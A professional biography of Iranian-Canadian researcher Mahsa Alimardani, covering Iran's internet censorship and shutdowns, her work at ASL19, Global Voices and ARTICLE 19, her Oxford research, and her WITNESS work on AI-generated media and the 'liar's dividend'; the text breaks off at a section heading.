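# Mahsa Alimardani: A Professional Biography of the Iranian Digital-Rights Researcher

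## How did Mahsa Alimardani come to work on Iran's internet?

Mahsa Alimardani is an Iranian-Canadian researcher who studies how the Iranian state controls what people can read, say and send online. She is associate director of the Technology Threats & Opportunities programme at the human rights organisation WITNESS. She leads work there on generative AI and its effects on human rights, according to WITNESS's *Mahsa Alimardani, Associate Director*. She lives in the United Kingdom and is completing a part-time doctorate at the University of Oxford. She began researching digital rights in Iran in 2012, according to On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, a 2026 interview on the New York public radio station WNYC.

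### How Iran controls the internet

Researchers in this field use the term "information controls" for all the ways a state restricts, watches or shapes what people read and say online. The everyday control in Iran is filtering. When someone types a site's name into a browser, the device first looks up the site's numerical address on a Domain Name System (DNS) server, a kind of directory. In the tests reported in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025), the lookup returned a false address for more than 90 percent of the blocked domains, leading to a dead end inside Iran. In a second layer of filtering, equipment on the network checks the site's name and the requested page against a blacklist. If either matches, the equipment sends back a "Forbidden" page or breaks the connection.

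That second layer works only if it can read the request. In April 2015 Alimardani reported that Iran had blocked Global Voices, the citizen-media site she was then writing for, but that readers could still open it by typing "https" at the start of the address, according to Global Voices' *Latest posts by Mahsa Alimardani*. The "s" makes the browser encrypt its request.

A circumvention tool extends the same idea. It opens an encrypted connection to a computer outside the country, which fetches the blocked page and passes it back. The censor can see traffic going to that computer but not what it contains. Censors respond by recognising and blocking the tool's connections, and the developers then change them. In August 2014, Alimardani described such a contest over the anonymity network Tor, in which the government introduced new filtering rules from time to time and Tor's developers typically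 released a fix the same day. Using these tools is an offence in Iran.

The authorities can also shut down the internet altogether. They did so for more than five days in November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026). But shutdowns also hurt the state, because banks and ministries need the internet too. Alimardani made this point in an interview for Motherboard's *To Free Iran's Internet, Hacktivists Are Taking On the Supreme Council*, published before the June 2013 presidential election. "If they shut it off, it's to their disadvantage," she said, and the National Information Network (NIN) was a way to protect the parts the state relied on.

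The NIN, Iran's domestic network, handles traffic inside the country separately from the gateways to the outside. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) explains that this lets the authorities restrict foreign access for chosen groups of users while leaving local services running. Alimardani also passed on a rumour in 2013 that the government might switch over to the NIN during the election. Officials did not announce the network's "unveiling" until 2016, when she asked in print what was new about it. Her reasoning about cost has proved more accurate. According to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026), the authorities slowed and cut connections locally after protests began on December 28, 2025, while the NIN stayed largely in service. They moved to a full shutdown only on January 8. A later blackout of the global internet lasted 88 days, until early June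 2026, the longest on record for any country according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*.

The Iranian state became concerned about online footage in 2009. Millions of people protested against that year's disputed presidential election, security forces turned their weapons on them, and a video of a young woman's death, that of Neda Agha-Soltan, spread around the world. Alimardani told On the Media that this was among the first times protest footage had gone viral. Until then the government had been able to manage coverage by keeping foreign reporters out and frightening local ones. Sima Sahar Zerehi, writing in the Toronto newspaper *Shahrvand* in 2013, argued that officials learned in the summer of 2009 that they also needed a strategy for bloggers and anyone with a camera.

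Iran then built much of its present system of internet control. The authorities blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and a new Cyber Crime Law led to a thirteen-member committee that decides which sites to filter. In March 2012 the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, moved internet policy to a new Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which answers to him rather than to the elected president.

### Toronto and Amsterdam

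Alimardani grew up mostly outside Iran, in a family that left around the time of the 1988 prison massacres, in which the state killed between 2,800 and 5,000 political prisoners. She told On the Media that she grew up hearing about the mass graves. She said that a man raised in Iran, whose father had survived the prisons, learned of the killings only after he left, because nobody had documented them or covered them in the media there. She told this story to explain why a record matters to collective memory, and did not present it as her reason for taking up the subject.

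Her first degree was in political science, at the University of Toronto. She also had a background in journalism and had worked on communications with organisations such as Médecins Sans Frontières, according to DATACTIVE's *Mahsa Alimardani*, a profile from her later research group. She then spent two years as research manager of ASL19, a Toronto group that helped Iranians get past censorship. The name refers to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on freedom of expression. (ARTICLE 19, the organisation she joined later, is a separate body with the same inspiration.)

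Ali Karimzadeh Bangi founded ASL19 in 2011 under Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory that had been reporting on Iranian censorship since 2005. Citizen Lab had also developed Psiphon, a circumvention tool that combines several kinds of encrypted connection, which a spin-off company was maintaining by then. ASL19 distributed Psiphon to people in Iran, taught them to use it, and passed their complaints to the developers. It had begun with surveys asking Iranians what they needed. A staff member told Zerehi that the team expected no responses and got 3,412.

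Black (2013), in the *Toronto Star* article *Iranian-Canadians enable Internet access for countrymen back home*, estimated that Psiphon had 500,000 to 900,000 users in Iran. Motherboard put the figure at roughly a million a day. Psiphon (2013) itself reported as many as 1.5 million different users in a normal week, which is compatible with a lower daily figure, since not everyone connects every day. But the company also distributed its software through broadcasters and other human rights groups, so these numbers measure demand for Psiphon better than they measure ASL19's own reach.

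Alimardani worked on research, while her colleague Pasha Haghighi dealt with users in Iran. "We outreach to the English world", she told Zerehi. She followed what was circulating in Iranian media and among internet users, made Persian-language scholarship available in English, and ran most of the content of the Iran Media Program, a partner project at the University of Pennsylvania. In spring 2013 the team was documenting news about the coming election. That November, ASL19 and Psiphon published a joint report on information controls during the election, according to Citizen Lab's *asl19* page.

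In April 2014, while she was ASL19's research manager, Alimardani wrote an article for the site Good Authority with the journalist Fred Petrossian and the blogger and engineer Arash Abadpour. They asked why "Blogestan", the once lively world of Persian blogs, had faded. The article drew on a report by Petrossian, Abadpour and others, which was based on a survey of 165 blog readers, interviews with 20 bloggers and a crawl of 24,205 blogs. Only a fifth of the prominent blogs of 2008 and 2009 were still online in autumn 2013. Nearly half of the reformist blogs in the sample had been filtered or removed, compared with 2.8 percent of the conservative ones. One blogger recalled interrogators producing a stack of printed posts with passages highlighted.

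Repression was only part of their explanation. Readers and writers had also moved to Facebook and other social networks, which brought far more Iranians into public discussion but made it shallower, as likes and shares replaced long arguments. The survey doesn't show how much each cause contributed. About 31 percent of respondents said social media had reduced their blog reading, and 28.5 percent said it had increased it.

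By November 2014 Alimardani was studying for a master's degree at the University of Amsterdam. Her research master's thesis there was on contentious politics (protest and other collective challenges to authority) and information controls in Iran. She was also a research assistant at DATACTIVE, a university group led by the media scholar Stefania Milan, from its start. With Milan she wrote a book chapter, *The Internet as a Global/Local Site of Contestation*, comparing how Iranians used Twitter and the messaging app Telegram. The chapter treated Telegram as an "emancipatory communication technology". She was warier of the app in her journalism from the same years. In 2015 she asked whether Telegram had put its users at risk by blocking features at the government's request.

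### Writing and editing for Global Voices

Most of what Alimardani published in this period appeared on Global Voices, much of it in the site's Advocacy section, which covers censorship and online rights. The best available dates for her time as the site's Iran editor come from Global Voices' *Newsroom update* (2018), which lists her in the post from mid-2014 to the end of September 2018, when she left for a fellowship with the Open Technology Fund. Petrossian's author page at Global Voices lists him in the same post from May 2006 to January 2015, so either the two overlapped for some months or one of the dates is imprecise. Chaos Computer Club's *Mahsa Alimardani*, a speaker profile from December 2017, credits her with five years as editor. This is probably a mistake, since it would mean she started in 2012, before her first article for the Advocacy section.

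That first article, from October 2013, was about Hassan Rouhani, the new president, who had campaigned on a freer internet and was tweeting on a platform his government blocked. In the version reposted as Citizen Lab's *Rouhani's Tweets Leave Users Wondering* (2013), Alimardani welcomed the tweets as an exercise in free expression but objected to the inequality of ordinary Iranians having to break the law to read what their ministers posted. She thought Rouhani could fix this because his office had appointed seven of the filtering committee's thirteen members, which put the decision "within firm grasp" of the new government. The inequality has since grown. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes networks of approved accounts that kept posting to X, formerly Twitter, while the shutdown silenced nearly everyone else.

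Eight months later she was much less hopeful. Alimardani and Petrossian (2014) wrote *Iran's Internet Under Hassan Rouhani* in response to the sentencing of the bloggers behind Narenji, a technology site that ran news and product reviews. The authorities had arrested them in December 2013, and a court in Kerman province sentenced them to between one and eleven years without making clear who had received which term. The article sets out two readings of Rouhani. In the first, he was fighting real battles against institutions he didn't control, with his veto of the committee's decision to block WhatsApp as evidence. In the second, he was playing the good cop in a routine that kept the system as it was.

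The later article does not choose between these, but it counts only six Rouhani appointees among the committee's thirteen members. The earlier list of his appointees included the representative of the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, and the later list does not. The whole case for holding Rouhani responsible had rested on his appointees being a majority, and neither article explains the change. The later article also says that an Iranian who used the internet to speak freely was as likely to go to jail as before Rouhani took office.

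The Narenji bloggers got out on bail that autumn, but Saeed Malekpour, the subject of Alimardani's October article for Global Voices (2014), remained in prison. Malekpour, a web developer and permanent resident of Canada, had written an open-source program for uploading images, which other people used for pornography. He was arrested in 2008 while visiting his dying father. After a trial that reportedly lasted fifteen minutes, the court sentenced him to death, but the sentence was later commuted to life in prison. State television repeatedly broadcast a confession that he said he had made under torture.

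Alimardani asked what purpose such a prosecution served. The human rights lawyer Gissou Nia, a spokesperson for the campaign to free Malekpour, told her it was meant to frighten freelance programmers, since none of them can know where their code will end up. Abadpour thought it showed that officials knew little about software and saw conspiracy everywhere. Alimardani wrote about Malekpour again in 2015 and 2016, when Global Voices' *Help End the Imprisonment of Iranian Web Developer Saeed Malekpour* (2016) asked readers to join a Twitter campaign at a set hour. She was openly campaigning on the case while reporting on it.

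As editor, she also tried to broaden the range of people writing about Iran. In *2018 Editorial Goals*, Alimardani (2018) noted that the site had one consistent contributor from the Ahwazi minority, an exiled activist, and planned to recruit Kurdish, Baha'i and Azeri writers because coverage of the protests of December 2017 and January 2018 had mostly missed the discontent in outlying provinces and among ethnic groups. She stepped down about six months after setting this goal.

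By then she had started the Oxford doctorate and was working for ARTICLE 19, for which she wrote *In Iran, state-sanctioned messaging apps are the new hallmark of internet nationalization* (2018). Global Voices published it in October, a few weeks after she left the editor's post. Iran had blocked Telegram, its most popular messaging app, that April. Alimardani argued that the same policy also involved making approved apps cheaper and safer to use than Telegram. The state offered developers about $260,000 for every million users they attracted and subsidised the data their apps used. Officials also threatened to prosecute people who ran popular food channels on Telegram unless they moved to a national app such as Soroush, which belongs to the state broadcaster. Registering for Soroush requires an Iranian SIM card, and getting one requires a national ID and a home address.

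She called this "porous" censorship. People could still reach Telegram with a circumvention tool, but doing so involved expense, effort and risk, all of which the state could increase. Her most telling example was a pair of apps, Hotgram and Telegram Talaee, that ran on Telegram's own technology and showed most of its channels. Both left out the channel of Radio Farda, the US-funded Persian news service, so users could believe they were on Telegram while seeing a censored version. Her own reporting also exposed a weakness in the argument. The national apps still had fewer users than their foreign competitors, so the pressure had not yet produced the intended migration.

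## What did Alimardani do at ARTICLE 19 and study at Oxford?

ARTICLE 19 is an international human rights organisation in London that campaigns for freedom of expression and access to information. Its work on Iran began before Alimardani was involved. In his foreword to its November 2017 brief *Tightening the Net*, David Diaz-Jogeix, its director of programmes, traced that work back to a 2006 analysis of Iran's press laws. In 2015 the organisation turned its research on the online habits that endangered Iranian activists into a Monopoly-style game called Iropoly. By its own count, stickers with the same advice as the game reached more than 500,000 Iranians through Telegram and other apps.

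Alimardani was working at ARTICLE 19 by December 2017. According to her Chaos Computer Club speaker profile from that month, she was leading some of the organisation's digital-rights projects on Iran while working on her doctorate. In autumn 2022, a little over a month into that year's protests, Jon Alterman introduced her as a senior researcher in *Protest, Social Media, and Censorship in Iran*, a podcast interview from the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2023 her brief covered the Middle East and North Africa, according to the programme of that year's re:publica conference in Berlin, and she held the same post in May 2024, according to that year's programme.

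She may have begun covering the whole region earlier than that. An undated biography on a University of Texas podcast site describes her as researching the whole region while she still held a fellowship and a residency that began in 2018. Either she took on the region early or someone combined an old biography with a newer one.

ARTICLE 19 publishes most of its Iran research under its own name, which makes it harder to tell which reports are Alimardani's. Its main series on Iran is "Tightening the Net".

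### The first reports

The series began in March 2016 with a report on the National Internet Project, an earlier name for the National Information Network. ARTICLE 19 (2016) put the government's 2015 spending on the project at $285 million. It welcomed faster domestic infrastructure but concluded that the authorities' main aim was to restrict access to the wider web and collect private information about users. It asked Iran to stop building any part of the network that would limit access to foreign sites, and asked investors to think carefully before funding the project.

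The second report, ARTICLE 19's *Tightening the Net* (February 2017), covered what Khamenei called the "soft war", a struggle over culture and ideology that he urged his supporters to fight online. Researchers interviewed 15 people who had taken part in hacking operations, most of them aged 18 to 22. The researchers also joined three private hacking groups and dozens of public ones to observe their members.

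They wanted to know whether the much-discussed "Iranian Cyber Army" existed. Officials had contradicted each other about it. In May 2010 a commander in the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with close ties to the Supreme Leader, boasted that their cyber army was the second strongest in the world. In September 2011 the Guards described it as a spontaneous grassroots movement.

The researchers could not establish how any such army was organised, but they found hacking groups that appeared to have official backing and little fear of the law. Instructors from one of them, Ashiyane, had taught hacking courses at Sharif University in Tehran. The cyber police announced in October 2015 that selling hacker training could be a crime, but seemed to leave Ashiyane alone.

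Much of the state's success came from low-tech methods. The authorities arrested activists who had taken few security precautions, obtained their account details through interrogation, often with torture, and used what they found to pursue other people. Publicity about the hackers then frightened everyone else. ARTICLE 19 described this as a "chilling effect", in which people who think the state is watching them censor themselves, even where it lacks the means to watch. This is plausible, but the interviews are weak evidence for it because all 15 interviewees were hackers, not users who had censored themselves. ARTICLE 19 recommended that Iran repeal its Computer Crimes Law entirely, withdraw support from the hacking groups and end any legal immunity they had.

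From May 2017 the series consisted of quarterly briefings. The fourth, in November, covered the closure of Cloob, an Iranian social network that had about 2.6 million members at its peak. Cloob was the kind of home-grown platform that the domestic network needed, but the authorities had blocked it three times over political comments and photographs of women showing their hair. Its founder, Mohammad Javad Shakouri Moghadam, wrote that he had started running a social network when doing so was "more dangerous than dealing crack and meth".

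The communications minister, Mohammad-Javad Azari Jahromi, said Cloob had closed because it lacked users. ARTICLE 19 replied that government meddling had driven users away. Both could be true, but the brief has no user survey that could settle the question. It relies on the founder's account and a journalist's complaint that Iranians did not trust local platforms with their privacy. Jahromi's remedy was a 30 percent discount on internet bills for people who used approved messaging apps.

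The brief's recommendations went to nearly everyone involved:

- The ministry should end the discount, which broke the principle that providers treat all traffic alike, and publish the reasons for its filtering decisions.
- The judiciary should release the people it had jailed for running Telegram channels that supported President Rouhani. Several had received sentences of three to five years.
- Telegram and Facebook should disclose their dealings with the Iranian government, and Telegram should do more to hide the identities of people who run channels.
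- Journalists should refuse the uncensored internet access that Jahromi was proposing to give them.

The last of these placed the heaviest burden on people with little power. ARTICLE 19 reasoned that special access for some would deepen the inequality between Iranian users. The Center for Human Rights in Iran, a New York group, worried that such access would also reward favourable coverage.

Alimardani covered much of the same material on December 27, 2017, in a one-hour talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. The programme entry, Chaos Computer Club's *Tightening the Net in Iran*, links to a report in the series and describes it as one the "Presenter Has Written". This is good evidence that she wrote at least one of the early reports, but not that she wrote them all.

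Much of the talk was about foreign companies. Apple was removing Iranian developers' apps from its store because it didn't want to deal with Iranian banks. Telegram had moved some of its servers into Iran, which raised the question of who could access the data on them. Twitter would not comment on whether it was negotiating with the government. The November brief gives another example of the same problem. Iran had unblocked Spotify that October, but Iranians still couldn't use it because the company refused connections from Iran to comply with US sanctions.

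Nationwide protests broke out the day after the talk. In March 2018, ARTICLE 19 published *Tightening the Net*, which covers internet controls during and after the protests.

### How the 2019 shutdown worked

ARTICLE 19's *Iran* (2020), on the November 2019 shutdown, is the most detailed technical account in the series. It lists Alimardani as the contact, and its acknowledgements include Project Ainita and several researchers who wished to remain anonymous, so it was clearly a group effort.

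The government raised fuel prices at midnight on November 15, and protests began almost at once. On November 16 the two largest mobile operators cut their data services. By about 2 p.m. the next day most other providers had gone offline too. Between November 16 and 21 connectivity was 4 to 7 percent, and most mobile users did not get the global internet back until November 27. During those days security forces killed at least 304 people, and unconfirmed reports put the number as high as 1,500.

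The Communications Regulatory Authority, part of the communications ministry, sent orders to internet providers, and each disconnected its own customers; there was no central switch. Iran's vaguely worded national security laws make such orders mandatory, and providers never challenge them.

The reconnection was just as deliberate. ARTICLE 19 obtained a text message giving an employee of one provider instructions for the first phase. Businesses, universities, religious organisations, police forces and news agencies could go back online if they used fixed internet addresses that the provider could put on a list. Home users had to stay offline, even if they had a fixed address. The instructions also excluded areas of unrest, so a university in Tabriz could reconnect while one in Ahvaz had to wait.

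This message is the strongest evidence in the report that the authorities were targeting protesters, because it sorts people by where the protests were. It is a single document from an anonymous source, who told ARTICLE 19 that other providers had received the same instructions. The message is consistent with what happened later, when Khuzestan, the province around Ahvaz, came back online a couple of weeks after most of the country.

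Banking, ride-hailing and local messaging apps kept working on the domestic network after some early glitches. Protesters had been using Waze, a foreign navigation app, to agree on where to block roads with parked cars. After Waze went offline, its Iranian rival Balad, which the authorities could monitor, advertised that it was still running.

The main gap was search. Iran's "domestic" search engines mostly drew their results from Google, and most crashed, so providers hurriedly put up a directory of local sites. Some officials argued that because the domestic network had stayed up, no shutdown had taken place, but ARTICLE 19 counts any loss of the global internet as a shutdown.

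The report is less conclusive about who was responsible. The National Security Council, led by the interior minister, gave the order, but ARTICLE 19 could not determine which factions had pushed for it. Some members of Rouhani's government apologised, while the interior minister defended the decision. ARTICLE 19 therefore called on Iran to document every decision about internet governance openly. It also criticised the United States for sanctions that had led American companies to stop hosting Iranian websites, which pushed those sites onto servers inside Iran. The sanctions also gave Iranian officials an argument for a network that Washington could not cut off.

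In November 2022, Alimardani took these findings to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Iran was then in the middle of an uprising over the death of Mahsa Jina Amini at the hands of the morality police. Her slides, *Iran’s Mahsa Amini Revolution* (Alimardani, 2022), cited the 2020 report for the earlier shutdown and described what had changed. The authorities were now imposing "mobile curfews", cutting off whole provinces such as Kurdistan, attacking circumvention tools directly, and blocking newer protocols that encrypt more of a connection.

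She quoted one explanation for the slow speeds Iranians were reporting, which was that there was plenty of bandwidth but the machines inspecting traffic for VPNs could not keep up with the volume. She suggested, among other things, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft return to "domain fronting", which disguises a connection to a blocked service as one to a large cloud company that a censor may be reluctant to block. She also pointed out that changes to US sanctions now allowed Google to open its cloud services to Iranians.

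On September 15, 2023, ARTICLE 19 published a report on the first anniversary of the uprising, and twelve days later it followed with a digital-rights briefing for the UK foreign office, according to its *Iran* page.

### The Supreme Council of Cyberspace

Alimardani's clearest credit is as "principal investigator" of ARTICLE 19's *Tightening the Net* (2024), a report on the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which sets internet policy under Khamenei. In the system it describes, a president has much less room to unblock social media than Alimardani had hoped in 2013.

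The Council had 27 members. Eighteen held their seats because they headed state institutions, seven of which the Supreme Leader supervised. He directly appointed the other nine members, all industry experts. This gave him power over 16 seats, a majority even without the elected government's members.

The Council's powers grew quickly in 2023. In February President Ebrahim Raisi made Mohammad Amin Aghamiri its secretary. Aghamiri had led a student branch of the Basij, the Revolutionary Guards' volunteer militia, and then headed the Communications Regulatory Authority while it restricted the internet during the 2022 protests. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions on him within five months. In May parliament exempted the Council's decrees from review by the Administrative Justice Court, where people can challenge government regulations that violate their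 rights. In August a parliamentary commission gave the Council's executive arm, the National Center of Cyberspace, authority over all blocking and filtering of platforms.

ARTICLE 19 then looked at how the Council was using these powers. One decree prohibited VPNs and pushed users towards domestic platforms. One plan would use an online monitoring system to help enforce the compulsory hijab, and another would share internet revenue with influencers who supported the government. By 2024 the Council had also expanded its goals for the domestic network. Besides separating domestic from foreign traffic, it now aimed to make the domestic share as large as possible and to move all servers and stored data into Iran.

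Parliament had still not passed the User Protection Bill, a plan for much tighter control of the internet, but the authorities had quietly put its main parts into effect without a vote. A campaign aimed at parliament could do little about that. ARTICLE 19 had campaigned against the bill with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now and more than 50 other organisations, according to its *Tightening the Net* series page.

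This may be why ARTICLE 19 addressed its 2024 recommendations to other governments and private entities, whereas most of the 2017 recommendations were addressed to Iranian ministries, judges and companies.

ARTICLE 19 also predicted that newly elected president Masoud Pezeshkian would change little, despite his campaign promise of free access to the internet. This has mostly proved correct. The Council adopted a 32-article resolution on lifting filtering but did not publish it. The draft provisions that reached the press included state-approved copies of apps, and Filterwatch's *The New Supreme Council of Cyberspace Resolution Aims to Intensify Information Controls* (2025) concluded that the government wanted to extend its restrictions at a lower financial and social cost. According to Filterwatch's *Digital Repression in Iran*, the authorities used the same resolution at universities in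 October 2025 to expand tiered access, which gives different groups different versions of the internet. Jahromi's 2017 offer to journalists was an early version of tiered access.

The series has continued since Alimardani left. ARTICLE 19's *Tightening the Net* (2026) is about China's part in building Iran's censorship system.

### The doctorate, the fellowship and the residency

Alimardani began a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, at the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2017. She studies information controls and political communication in authoritarian settings, with Iran as her case. Her profile there lists Telegram, which Iran blocked six months after she started the degree, first among her research interests.

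She does not appear to have submitted the thesis. Her Oxford profile gives no end date for her studies, and WITNESS and Tech Policy Press, a site she contributes to, still describe her as a doctoral researcher or candidate. All three profiles list her current job, so they are not left over from earlier years. She has studied part-time while working for human rights organisations, which is probably much of the reason the doctorate has taken nine years.

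Alimardani left Global Voices in autumn 2018 to become a Senior Information Controls Fellow of the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded body that supports anti-censorship technology. She held the fellowship at Oxford. (The Texas biography names the "Open Technology Institute", a different organisation, apparently by mistake.) In the same academic year she was a resident student at the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, part of Oxford's law faculty. The faculty's profile describes her research as a combination of political science, data science, security studies and the study of science and technology. She was still working on ARTICLE 19's Iran projects at the time. The fellowship had ended by 2023.

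### The academic papers

Her published academic work consists of a few co-written pieces. *The Internet as a Global/Local Site of Contestation*, a 2018 book chapter with Stefania Milan, examines how the internet can connect local and global protest in a country with an almost closed political arena. Alimardani and Milan used interviews and desk research, and their main case was the 2016 parliamentary election, in which they thought Telegram had helped Iranians act as democratic citizens. Interviews can show how people used the app and what they believed it did for them, but not whether it changed the result. The chapter also relies heavily on one platform at one moment.

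Alimardani wrote two later papers with Mona Elswah, who was a fellow doctoral student at Oxford and a core member of the university's research project on computational propaganda. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Dr Mona Elswah* lists later work on content moderation in the Global South and teaching at Cairo University.

*Online Temptations* (Alimardani and Elswah, 2020) is a short, case-based essay on religious misinformation during the first months of COVID-19. The term covers misleading religious guidance, misread scripture and false claims to divine knowledge. In Iran, a fringe cleric called Ayatollah Tabrizian, known to followers as "the father of Islamic medicine", advised people with the virus to apply cotton dipped in violet oil to the anus. The advice spread from his Telegram channel, which had more than 200,000 followers, and people shared it both as a joke and as a prescription.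 Aparat, Iran's alternative to YouTube, left his official pages up because its moderation followed the state's censorship rules, which did not cover bad medical advice from clerics.

The other main case was a set of Arabic-language YouTube videos, viewed millions of times, which warned that a divine sound in the middle of Ramadan 2020 would kill 70,000 people and deafen another 70,000. The videos relied on a false hadith, an invented saying of the Prophet Muhammad. Al-Azhar, Egypt's leading religious authority, publicly denounced them, but they stayed online and kept earning money. Alimardani and Elswah argued that moderators can't catch this kind of falsehood without knowing how scholars authenticate hadiths, and that platforms should train their staff in this.

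The essay is best read as a "snapshot", as they called it. They did not sample posts systematically, so their claim that religious misinformation survives longer online than other kinds is a reasonable guess from a few examples. They were careful not to blame clerics for Iran's death rate, but they did say that clerical opposition to medical advice had polarised the public, an effect they did not measure. In the abstract, they also called the phenomenon "uniquely regional", which seems inconsistent with the essay's own examples from India, the United States and the Greek Orthodox church.

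In the second paper, *Propaganda Chimera*, Elswah and Alimardani (2021) studied Iranian influence operations in Arabic, covert campaigns in which state-linked accounts pose as something else. They analysed more than 9.3 million tweets from 2008 to 2020, from datasets Twitter had released, which is far more data than in the first paper.

Elswah had worked on the subject before. In *Iranian Digital Interference in the Arab World*, Elswah, Howard and Narayanan (2019) examined the Arabic tweets from 770 accounts with possible Iranian origins. They found that the accounts made little attempt to talk to Arab users and mostly promoted websites. More than 69 percent of the links went to pro-Iranian news sites in Arabic. Arabic was only the third most common language in the accounts' tweets.

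With the larger dataset, Elswah and Alimardani concluded that Iran's primary target was the Arab world, despite the attention the United States gave to operations against itself. Hardly anyone engaged with the tweets. They proposed that such campaigns, which they called "perception" operations, get their power from their reputation, because a government gains if others believe it can meddle effectively in their politics, even when almost no one reads its posts.

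The finding about low engagement is firmer than the idea about reputation. However, it covers only the accounts that Twitter found and attributed to Iran, so a more successful operation that escaped detection would be missing from the data. It also measures reactions on Twitter, while much of Iran's effort went into the websites the tweets promoted. The idea about reputation needs different evidence, because tweets with few replies can show that a campaign failed to reach people, but not that governments or the public feared it anyway.

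## What does Alimardani do at WITNESS, and what has that work found?

At ARTICLE 19, Alimardani mostly studied how the Iranian state stops people from publishing. At WITNESS, she also studies why the public may not believe evidence that is published. WITNESS helps people use video and technology to defend their rights in five regions, including the Middle East and North Africa. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI*, her programme, Technology Threats & Opportunities, engages early with technologies that could strengthen or weaken trust in audio and video.

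She joined WITNESS between 2024 and July 2025. The start of that range is uncertain because the 2024 re:publica profile reused its text from the year before. An Advertising Week speaker profile from 2025 lists the new post without giving a month. The earliest firmly dated publication that lists it is an article from July 28, 2025.

She also has three advisory roles, according to WITNESS. She is a "Guardrails Advisor" for De|Center, which works on human rights in technology design, and a committee member for the Digital Rights Fund of SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group. She belongs to the Digital Democracy Network of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that has published two of her main articles on AI.

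Much of her work at WITNESS concerns the "liar's dividend", the advantage that the existence of convincing fakes gives to anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers coined the term in 2018, when they predicted that deepfakes would help liars pass off fakes as real and also dismiss real recordings as fake, without having to make a fake themselves.

### Two videos from the 2025 war

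Few reporters have the expertise to check such claims, so WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send it suspicious files, and forensic experts analyse them and explain the results. Zuzanna Wojciak helps run the service, and shirin anlen, a technologist who writes her name in lower case, leads WITNESS's research on detection.

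The service examined two videos from the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Alimardani wrote about both with Sam Gregory, WITNESS's executive director, in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (2025), which begins with Israel's bombing of Evin prison in Tehran on June 23. A contact in the city had sent WITNESS a real video of smoke over the prison. Israel's foreign minister posted a different clip, in which an apparently precise strike blew the prison gates apart.

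The minister's clip was probably AI-made. It contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article, and the Rapid Response Force's analysis also pointed to AI. The clip was on social media within an hour of the strike, and the BBC and Sky News shared it. The strike was real, but much less clean than the clip suggested. Human rights groups and other observers reported that it killed nearby residents, commuters and prisoners.

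The other video, which Iranian state media circulated on June 15, showed a bombed apartment building and wrecked cars on Borhan Street. Some of the Rapid Response Force's tools detected evidence of generative AI, and its experts noticed physical inconsistencies in the scene. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, found no conclusive signs of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory left the case unresolved. Nobody disputed that the street was struck or that there were civilian victims.

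The Evin finding is more secure because anyone can compare the clip with the older pictures, so it doesn't rest on detection software alone. The Borhan Street video offered little to compare. It was a recording of a monitor playing security-camera footage, and the refilming had removed the metadata and blurred the traces that detectors look for.

Many of the tools were also poorly suited to this kind of scene. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) explains that developers built many detectors to analyse faces, so they work poorly on explosions and fires. Ordinary editing can also mislead them. In a legal case against protesters in Georgia, a tool flagged a video as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a detail. Human experts recognised these as normal edits. The article describes selected cases and gives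 no overall error rate, so it doesn't show how often detectors fail.

### Counting the dead of January 2026

Iranian officials had much more to deny after protests began in December 2025, because security forces killed thousands of people. The worst of the killing was on January 8 and 9, as the authorities cut off the internet.

Estimates of the death toll differ by more than a factor of ten. O'Donnell's *Using the dead to justify a war* cites an official figure of 3,117 and one of 36,500 from Iran International, a Saudi-linked television channel. The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), based in the United States, had verified 6,479 deaths by January 29, according to WITNESS (2026). Medical workers and a Health Ministry official put the toll above 30,000.

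Alimardani explained part of the gap to On the Media. HRANA checks deaths one at a time and doesn't hear about all of them. She knew of families so frightened by the process of retrieving a body that they would not let anyone record their child's name. Officials exploited the gap to call all the numbers lies, pointing out that HRANA's verified deaths and the roughly 12,000 cases it was still reviewing added up to well under 30,000. This argument works only if HRANA knows of every death, and HRANA admits that it may never have access to every case.

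HRANA's count is best read as a minimum. It was already more than twice the government's figure and has since grown to over 6,700, with 11,744 cases under investigation in April. By July, HRANA had compiled a 1,350-page record of names. The estimates above 30,000 may be closer to the truth, but they rely on hospital reports and anonymous officials and are much harder to check.

Officials also claimed that protest videos and chants were AI-made. In January, Alimardani wrote in The Atlantic that "the liar's dividend redounds to the regime more than anyone else". WITNESS quotes this line without naming the essay, which is almost certainly *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran*. It is unclear whether she had a co-author.

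In her best-known example, from December 28, someone in a tall building filmed a lone protester sitting down in front of armed security forces on motorcycles in Tehran. A screenshot spread widely, and many people compared it to the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square. The picture was blurry, so somebody sharpened it with an AI tool, which merged two of the officers into one. Israel's official Persian-language account then shared the altered version. This let the Iranian government's supporters present a real protest as an Israeli fabrication, while jailed protesters were being forced to confess to working for Israel.

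Two days later, an account that claimed to belong to the exiled opposition group Mojahedin-e-Khalq accused others of dubbing monarchist chants over protest footage. Alimardani traced the supposedly dubbed video and found that the same account had posted it first. She concluded that the account was a pro-government impostor that had created both the fake video and the accusation. Posting first is good evidence that the account staged the affair, but it doesn't show who ran the account. For that, she relied on the government's record of posing as opposition groups online.

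Some suspicion was justified, because fakes were circulating too. Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*, reported that the monitoring group NewsGuard had found seven AI-generated protest videos with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government made them.

### Fake forensics

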